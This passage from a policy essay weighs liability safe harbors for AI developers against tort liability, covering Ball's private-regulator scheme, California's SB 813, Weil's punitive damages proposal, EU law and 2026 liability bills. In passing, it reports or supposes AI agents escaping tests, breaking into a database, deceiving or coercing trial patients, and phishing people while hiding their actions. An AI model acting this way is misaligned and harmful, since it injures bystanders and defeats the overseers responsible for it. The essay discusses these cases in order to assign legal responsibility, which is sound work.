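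### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) to move most regulation to private organizations. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of dangerous medical answers, and license several private regulators to achieve them. These regulators would write detailed rules, check compliance and compete for clients on cost and efficiency. Each AI developer would have to buy regulation from one of them but could switch to another.

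Hadfield and Clark's scheme needs no safe harbor, because the law would require developers to take part. Later proposals made participation voluntary and used liability protection to attract developers. A private regulator in a voluntary scheme has power over a developer only while the developer thinks the protection is worth the burden of following the rules.

### Ball's proposal

The most detailed voluntary scheme comes from Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote it while a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private governance of AI. It works like this:

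1. A legislature creates a commission to license private regulators that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer may choose one of them and apply for a certificate.
3. The regulator checks that the developer meets its published safety and security standards, and audits the developer every year.
4. While the certificate is valid, the developer is not liable in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
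5. The developer loses the protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the regulator withdraws the certificate because the developer broke the standards.
6. The commission periodically audits each regulator and can revoke the license of one that has been negligent, for example by ignoring violations. Every developer which that regulator certified then loses its protection.

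The scheme protects developers only against liability for misuse of their AI. It would probably block the suit over the Florida State University shooting, unless OpenAI had been at least grossly negligent. It would not affect the user who followed a chatbot's advice on painkillers, because she did not misuse the chatbot. A developer would also remain liable if its model escaped from a test and defrauded people.

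In an earlier post on Hyperdimensional, Ball proposed broader protection, covering all tort liability, under which the painkiller user would have had to prove gross negligence or worse. The later paper also suggests weaker versions. For harms above a threshold such as $500 million, the protection could shrink to a rebuttable presumption or disappear. The law could instead offer only a rebuttable presumption in all tort cases, though he expects some developers would then decline to join.

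Ball's main argument against litigation is that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone network. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company, he argues, and no company could afford to pay for everything people do with such a technology. Negligence depends partly on whether a harm was foreseeable, and almost any human act is a foreseeable use of intelligence. Ball also objects that juries have no expertise in AI, that most cases end in a settlement or dismissal that sets no precedent, and that claimants tend to sue the richest company involved. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Anyone it harmed would have found Anthropic the easiest company to sue, however little Anthropic was to blame.

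The practical objections are more convincing than the analogy. A phone company does not normally listen to calls, but a developer that runs its own chatbot processes every request and can refuse some of them. Ball includes monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that only developers can take primary responsibility for. He points out that only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85 percent under the federal program for people injured by vaccines. But that program compensates people in place of a lawsuit, and his scheme includes no such compensation.

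In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht supports the general approach but doubts that it would work when the stakes are highest. A company that believes it is about to release a world-changing system may not care about lawsuits and could opt out. The government would then need its own experts to intervene, but it might not have kept any if private regulators had been doing the daily work. Leicht also expects national security to interfere. Officials might exempt developers of strategically important models, or impose security requirements so expensive that few private regulators could enter the market. He also argues that the scheme discourages lawmakers from fixing liability law, because developers will join only if they still fear litigation. New industries outside the scheme would continue to suffer from the unreformed law.

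When a reader on Hyperdimensional wanted developers to remain liable for bad outcomes, Ball replied that a catastrophe would bankrupt most of them, and that companies tend to ignore risks of that size. If he is right, Leicht's first objection becomes stronger, because a developer that ignores the risk of ruinous lawsuits won't accept strict rules to avoid them. The scheme would then have to attract developers mainly through protection from smaller suits. Another reader thought that no existing safety assessment was good enough to support a certificate. Ball replied that this was still true, though much less so than a year earlier, and that he expected the methods to mature.

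### California's SB 813

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began with stronger protection than Ball had proposed but ended with no safe harbor. Fathom was the bill's sponsor, the California term for the outside group behind a bill. Ball wrote that he had no role in drafting any legislation.

| Text of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit in court | What overcomes it |
|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | An affirmative defense to claims for injury or property damage | Intentional misconduct |
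| May 1, 2025 | A rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Admissible evidence that the court finds contrary to the presumption |
| January 5, 2026 | No special effect | Not applicable |
| September 9, 2026 (signed law) | The audit is relevant but not conclusive | Other evidence, weighed in the usual way |

Under the first text, the state attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) to certify AI models and applications. The defense would have protected anyone sued over a certified system, including businesses that only used it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.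 Ball's scheme would have covered only misuse and withdrawn protection in cases of gross negligence.

The committee objected that such protection would remove an important reason to be careful. In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that protected only developers. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes how a claimant could overcome the presumption, which would have been easy to do. In the painkiller case, the employee's ignored report would probably have been enough to overcome it.

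The January 5, 2026 version of the bill removed the presumption. It also gave a new state commission the power to designate certifiers, which it renamed "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the IVOs' duties but no effect on lawsuits. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the framework lacked "clear incentives". The Senate passed the bill 31–7. In July, an Assembly committee added a sentence on how courts should treat an audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators later removed the commission and gave its work to the state's Government Operations Agency.

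Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, as Chapter 179. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) provides that, in a suit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

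That is close to the ordinary rule on compliance. The sentence may spare a developer an argument over whether the jury can hear about its audit. It could also help claimants, because it covers any audit performed to the standard, favorable or not. If the developer ignored an auditor's criticism, that criticism would be useful evidence of negligence.

In 2025 business groups and consumer groups both opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" too vague and disliked the exclusion of industry from the MROs. TechNet wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies. The bill offered near-total immunity in return for certification, so opposition from the Chamber and TechNet suggests that this exchange appealed less to business than Ball had assumed, although both represent many companies besides AI developers.

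The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the defense was unnecessary because courts could already consider whether a company had met an MRO's standards. The final law largely adopts their position. By July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection no longer listed the group as a registered opponent. Supporters by then included the Alliance for Secure AI and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization. TechNet remained opposed, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

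### Would certifiers stay strict?

Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify as MROs, and named itself as one of them. It therefore hoped to exercise the power that the bill would create. Under the bill, each applicant would also audit its own independence from the industry.

Even a certifier with no such ties has a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay it, because a strict certifier can lose clients to a lax one. The committee warned of a race to the bottom. The signed law forbids any payment that depends on the result of an assessment, but it lets an IVO charge the company it assesses at market rates, so an IVO that gives a harsh assessment may still lose next year's contract.

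Ball's main safeguard is the power to revoke a regulator's license, which removes protection from all its clients at once. This should give developers a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lax. In an example on Hyperdimensional, he imagines two developers, Ganthropic and BlopenAI, that share a regulator. The regulator lets Ganthropic skip an expensive security fix, and an attacker steals the data of hundreds of millions of users. The regulator loses its license, and Ganthropic struggles to find another that will accept it. BlopenAI, which did nothing wrong, can move to a new regulator.

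The example also shows why revocation is a weak safeguard. If BlopenAI can easily move to another regulator, it had little reason to avoid a lax one. If moving is hard, revocation punishes an innocent company, and officials will hesitate to use it, especially against a regulator that has certified most of the industry. Ball acknowledges on Hyperdimensional that revocation would be very expensive for a state and that the harm would need to be "quite bad" to justify it.

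Revocation may also come too late for people who have already been hurt. Under the 2025 versions of SB 813, protection depended on whether the system had a certificate at the time of the injury. Ball has suggested making developers retroactively liable for harm serious enough to make them lose their certificate. That would give them a much stronger reason to choose a careful regulator, but it would also make the protection less certain, and certainty is a large part of what he wants to offer.

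Ball suggests keeping regulators independent by requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies, barring recent industry employees from regulators' boards, or limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These rules would shrink an already small pool of experts. In a letter on a related bill in California, business groups including TechNet described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", with no settled procedures or professional rules for auditors.

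These safeguards all require a government that can tell a good certifier from a bad one. Several groups doubted that California's attorney general had the staff or technical knowledge to do so. When the bill moved the task to a seven-member commission, the Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not understand AI safety in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. Ball prefers private regulators partly because he expects government to be underfunded and slow to adopt new technology. Supervising a few private regulators takes fewer people than testing every model, but the supervisors still need to understand the tests.

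Bova, Di Stefano and Han reached a related conclusion in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), a mathematical model of regulatory markets in which companies and private regulators gradually adopt whatever behavior pays best. They compared two ways for a government to reward regulators. Under the first, regulators earn a bounty only when they catch unsafe behavior. Companies learn to adjust their conduct to how closely regulators are looking, which gives regulators little reason to invest in better tests. The second method works better in the model. It pays regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behavior they should have detected.

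The result is theoretical and assumes that the government provides the rewards, whereas under SB 813 developers would pay the certifiers. It still supports penalizing certifiers for what they miss, as Ball's revocation rule would. But the penalty works only if the government sometimes checks certified systems itself and finds what the certifier missed.

### Audits in other states and Congress

Bills in Ohio (HB 628) and Minnesota (SF 4636) propose the kind of presumption that California abandoned. Connecticut chose a pilot program for verification in SB 5. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits of developers that make the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditors must report any material departure from the law's requirements and disclose their own conflicts of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

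In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that is closer to Hadfield and Clark's original idea. A federal center would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year to check whether they comply and whether their safety policies are adequate. The center could suspend the license of an IVO that performs poorly and refer violations to the Attorney General. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions no liability protection in its summaries of the Illinois bill and the federal draft. If audits are compulsory, a legislature doesn't need a safe harbor to persuade developers to accept them, but it could still offer one to developers that meet a higher standard.

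## Whether safe harbors weaken the incentive to be safe

Even if certifiers stayed strict, a certified developer might have less reason to do any further safety work. The California Senate Judiciary Committee made this argument against the first text of SB 813. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments for the Institute for Law & AI, made it against broad safe harbors in general. In outline, the argument runs:

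1. Fear of lawsuits makes developers take precautions that no written standard requires.
2. Safety standards for AI are incomplete and soon go out of date.
3. A developer with a safe harbor gains nothing in court by exceeding the standard.
4. It therefore stops at the standard, and victims bear the losses that further precautions would have prevented.

### Replies to the argument

Weil and Arnold think lawsuits produce extra care because nobody has to specify the precautions in advance, as a regulator must. A company that pays for the harm it causes will look for precautions itself, and it usually knows its own system best.

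Defenders of safe harbors doubt that courts give companies such clear guidance. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas who favored a federal moratorium on state AI rules, argues that judges lack the technical expertise to apply liability consistently, according to Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). Courts are also slow, and a developer may have replaced a model several times before a court rules on it. Weil answers that officials' lack of expertise is a reason to prefer liability, because it lets companies choose their own precautions. This argument is stronger for strict liability than for negligence, because in a negligence case a court still has to judge those precautions.

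Weil concedes that courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been safer. He expects courts to ask AI developers whether they used well-established safety techniques, not whether they should have built such a model. If he is right, negligence law often requires little more than a good standard would, so a safe harbor from negligence claims weakens the incentive to be safe less than its critics suppose. It weakens the incentive much more where the developer knew of a specific danger, as in the painkiller case, or where the law would otherwise impose strict liability.

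Few people dispute that AI standards are incomplete. Academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 argued that independent experts could adapt standards faster than a government agency. The bill's first version required each certifier to specify which model updates would need a new certificate. The Judiciary Committee replied that no certification process can anticipate every risk of a system used in open-ended settings. Faster revision would shorten the time a publicly known danger is missing from the standard, but it would do little about a danger only the developer has noticed.

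The committee also thought the bill would discourage companies from looking for dangers in the certified systems they used. A company lost the defense only for intentional misconduct, so it was safer in court if it had never examined the system. Also removing protection for gross negligence would reduce this problem, because deliberate ignorance can itself be grossly negligent.

Developers have reasons besides lawsuits to exceed a standard, including the risk of losing customers. But Weil points out that this risk protects users much better than bystanders. If an AI agent steals the identity of someone who was never its developer's customer, that person cannot respond by switching to a competitor.

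Liability can also drive useful products off the market. By the mid-1980s, Americans were filing more than 200 suits a year over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and two of its three domestic manufacturers withdrew. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation program for injured patients and limits on lawsuits. Weil thinks this fear is overstated for AI, because a technology as valuable as its supporters expect will attract investment even if developers pay for the harm. The large developers have kept releasing chatbots while families sue them, but a startup that could not afford one long trial is more likely to give up. Weil and Arnold accept, however, that limiting liability may be justified in fields such as healthcare, where injuries are common even when everyone takes proper care and courts may blame the wrong people.

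### When immunity makes a developer safer

How much a safe harbor weakens a developer's incentive to be safe depends on how much the developer could pay. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and the developer is strictly liable. A certified standard costs $10 million a year and cuts the chance to 0.6 percent. A further measure costs $5 million and cuts it to 0.4 percent. The table adds the cost of the precautions to the damages the developer should expect to pay.

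| Precautions | Yearly chance of harm | Developer that can pay in full | Developer with $2 billion | Either developer, if certification brings full immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $100 million | $20 million | No immunity |
| Standard only | 0.6% | $70 million | $22 million | $10 million |
| Standard and further measure | 0.4% | $55 million | $23 million | $15 million |

The developer that can pay damages in full adopts both measures, because that costs it least. If certification brings immunity, it does only what the standard requires, which saves it $5 million but raises the expected harm to other people from $40 million to $60 million a year.

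The developer with $2 billion is **judgment-proof**, meaning it could not pay the full damages for a harm it might cause. It goes bankrupt whether the harm is $2 billion or $10 billion, so it ignores the difference. Under liability alone it adopts neither measure, because its expected cost is $20 million if it does nothing and $22 million if it follows the standard. Immunity lowers the cost of following the standard to $10 million, so the developer adopts it, and the expected harm falls from $100 million to $60 million. The safe harbor therefore makes this developer safer, even though it makes the other one more dangerous.

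In this example, any developer that could pay more than $2.5 billion in damages adopts both measures without a safe harbor. The leading AI companies could pay that much, so they don't seem to need immunity as an incentive here. But the threshold rises with the cost of the precautions. If both measures cost a hundred times as much, it would be $250 billion, which few companies in the world could pay. The argument for a safe harbor is therefore strongest for very expensive precautions against enormous harms, but those are also the precautions for which a standard is hardest to write.

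The example leaves out several things that matter:

- **The content of the standard.** If the standard included the further measure, certification would cost $15 million, and both developers would still buy it.
- **Compensation.** Without immunity, the victims of the poorer developer would share up to $2 billion. With it they receive nothing.
- **Uncertainty.** Nobody can measure a yearly risk of 0.6 percent from an AI model with any confidence, and a certifier could approve a standard that reduces the risk much less.
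- **Other motives.** Managers also fear regulators, criminal charges and the loss of their company, so even a judgment-proof developer may take more care than the table implies.

A legislature could also correct the poorer developer's incentives by requiring insurance. If the premium reflected the full $10 billion and fell when the developer took precautions, the developer would have the same incentives as the richer one. Weil and Arnold stress that this works only if liability remains. A company that nobody can sue has no liability losses to insure, so a broad safe harbor would also remove the insurer's reason to check the company's safety.

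### Weil's alternative

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes strict liability for harm from certain dangerous features of AI systems. It also proposes punitive damages in cases of smaller harm, to account for related risks too large for anyone to compensate or insure. In one example, an AI system assigned to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug deceives or coerces them when honest methods fail. The developer can compensate those patients, but a more powerful system with the same flaw might cause a catastrophe, after which there might be no functioning court or solvent defendant. Weil would make the developer pay punitive damages for that risk in the patients' case.

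In its simplest form, his formula is:

*Punitive damages = expected harm that nobody could compensate ÷ probability of a smaller case that can be compensated*

In the earlier example, the developer has $2 billion, so a catastrophe would leave $8 billion of the harm unpaid. At a 1 percent yearly chance, the expected unpaid harm is $80 million a year. If the same flaw has a 10 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that year, the punitive award for that accident is $80 million divided by 0.1, or $800 million. The developer now expects to pay $20 million a year for the catastrophe and $80 million in punitive damages, which together equal the full expected harm. Precautions lower the expected payment in proportion to the expected harm, so the developer adopts both measures, as its richer competitor does.

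Weil refines the formula by assigning more of the punitive damages to cases where preventing the small accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. If a chatbot gives a wrong painkiller dose through simple error, the punitive award might be small, because fixing that error would do little to stop a model from helping to build a weapon.

Critics object that a jury cannot estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Weil and Arnold reply that regulators face the same uncertainty, and that a court decides later, with evidence about how the system behaved. This is a fair defense of liability in general, but the size of a punitive award depends directly on that probability estimate, and two honest experts could differ by a factor of a thousand.

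Although the scheme awards damages only after someone is hurt, Weil argues that developers would act in advance because they would expect the award. That holds only if the flaw is likely to cause a smaller accident before a catastrophe. If the chance of the smaller accident were 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the award would be $8 billion, which the developer could not pay. If the flaw appeared only in the catastrophe, there would be no earlier case in which to award damages.

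Weil would therefore require developers to carry insurance. But Dean Ball observed that no insurer really wanted to cover advanced AI. Weil accepts that a developer who cannot persuade an insurer that its system is safe enough should not deploy it. That would make the insurer something like a licensing authority, and an insurer that cannot model the risk might refuse to cover safe systems as well as dangerous ones.

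Constitutional law is a further obstacle to large punitive awards in the United States. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. If the patients' injuries came to $5 million, an $800 million award would be 160 times the compensation. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, which supports Weil's argument. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuries to people outside the case.

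The mildest safe harbors, such as Connecticut's and Texas's cybersecurity laws, limit only punitive damages and do not affect ordinary compensation. If a legislature adopted Weil's proposal, however, a similar safe harbor for AI would remove most of the deterrent against catastrophic risk.

### Evidence from medicine

The best evidence on the effects of legal protection comes from medicine. Under a 1990 law, Maine let doctors in four specialties use compliance with official guidelines as an affirmative defense. Doctors rarely invoked it, so researchers could learn little about safety from the experiment. Kachalia and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2014) reviewed past malpractice claims in Oregon and concluded that a guideline safe harbor would have changed the outcome in very few of them.

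*Defensive Medicine* (2019), by the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, provides stronger evidence from American military hospitals. Active-duty service members treated there cannot sue for malpractice, but their family members can. Immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. This supports the defenders of safe harbors, since it suggests that doctors provide some unnecessary care because they fear lawsuits.

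An earlier study by Frakes, in the *American Economic Review* (2013), suggests that the content of a legal standard strongly affects how doctors practice. When states stopped judging doctors by local custom and began judging them by national practice, the gap between state and national treatment rates shrank by 30 to 50 percent, evidently because doctors moved toward what the law expected. If AI developers respond the same way, a standard would spread quickly whether it was good or poor.

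These results apply only partly to AI. Military doctors without malpractice liability still answer to licensing boards and commanding officers, and medical guidelines are based on long experience with the same treatments. AI developers have no equivalent of a medical license, and AI standards are new.

### Do developers need protection before they accept standards?

The European Union's AI Act rewards companies for following standards without preventing injured people from suing them. A company that follows an official harmonised standard gets a **presumption of conformity**, which means regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company then does not have to find its own way to prove compliance.

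OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, although it gave them no protection from injury claims. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code was attractive because it offered a simpler way to show compliance with the AI Act, whose duties were already compulsory. The signings are therefore weaker evidence about whether developers would adopt an expensive standard that no law required.

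The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further in the claimant's favor. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software. It excludes information, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice is a software defect or only bad information. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. If a country misses the deadline, its existing law still governs claims between private parties, but courts must interpret that law in line with the directive where they can.

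A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Compliance helps the manufacturer much less. It provides a defense only if complying with legal requirements caused the defect, for example because a law required the feature that injured someone. A voluntary standard would not normally qualify, since the manufacturer could have chosen a safer design. If the painkiller chatbot had met every applicable standard, its developer could cite that as evidence of safety, but a court could still find the product defective.

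The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people prove fault-based claims, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation.

In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315's compulsory audits, apparently without getting liability protection in return. Their support is evidence against the claim that developers will accept outside scrutiny only in exchange for immunity, although both companies may have preferred the bill to stricter rules, and compulsory audits also bind their competitors. The case for an incentive is stronger in a voluntary scheme such as Ball's, because a developer that joins takes on costs its competitors can avoid.

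### Proposals to widen liability

Several American proposals from 2026 would expand developers' liability, the opposite of what a safe harbor does. They respond partly to a gap in liability that AI agents create. Weil imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The user could not reasonably have known, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design, would make the developer liable when the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct.

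In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) and hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents, which would impose both civil and criminal liability on developers and operators (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

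The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, has drafted two model bills for states. The first, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would classify the most capable models as products. Courts would consider the developer's testing, safeguards and monitoring, but compliance with a regulation or voluntary standard would not by itself defeat a claim. If a developer failed to produce its safety records, the court could assume the records were unfavorable to it. Standards would still matter as evidence, roughly as they do in the final version of California's SB 813.

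The second model bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, is almost the reverse of Illinois's SB 3444. It would impose strict liability for harms such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, close to the thresholds at which SB 3444 would have begun to protect developers. Injuries can also be added up over twelve months, so if the painkiller chatbot seriously injured 500 people in a year, its developer would be liable to them however careful it had been. But the bill does not require insurance, so the developer with $2 billion would still have too little to lose.

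If developers were already strictly liable, they would value a safe harbor's immunity more and might accept a tougher standard to get it, but victims would lose a stronger claim.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent firmly opposes shielding AI developers from liability. In September 2026 he told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety is to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, he accused the labs of warning about extinction while asking the government for a liability shield, which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people". He also held OpenAI's management responsible after the company's agents escaped a test and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to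 destroy humanity*).

Bessent rejected shifting responsibility to the government, but did not discuss protection that developers earn by meeting a standard. Even so, his position is hard to reconcile with the White House's March framework, which would stop states from penalizing developers for crimes that users commit. The two would be consistent if developers were responsible for what their models do on their own and users for what they do with the models, but many cases involve both the model's own behavior and the user's actions.

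His argument also assumes that the law already makes developers pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who must pay for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be. Stanciuc notes that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to get when an agent acted on its own. Congress or the states would probably have to pass something like the CLAIM Act before lawsuits could provide the safety Bessent expects.
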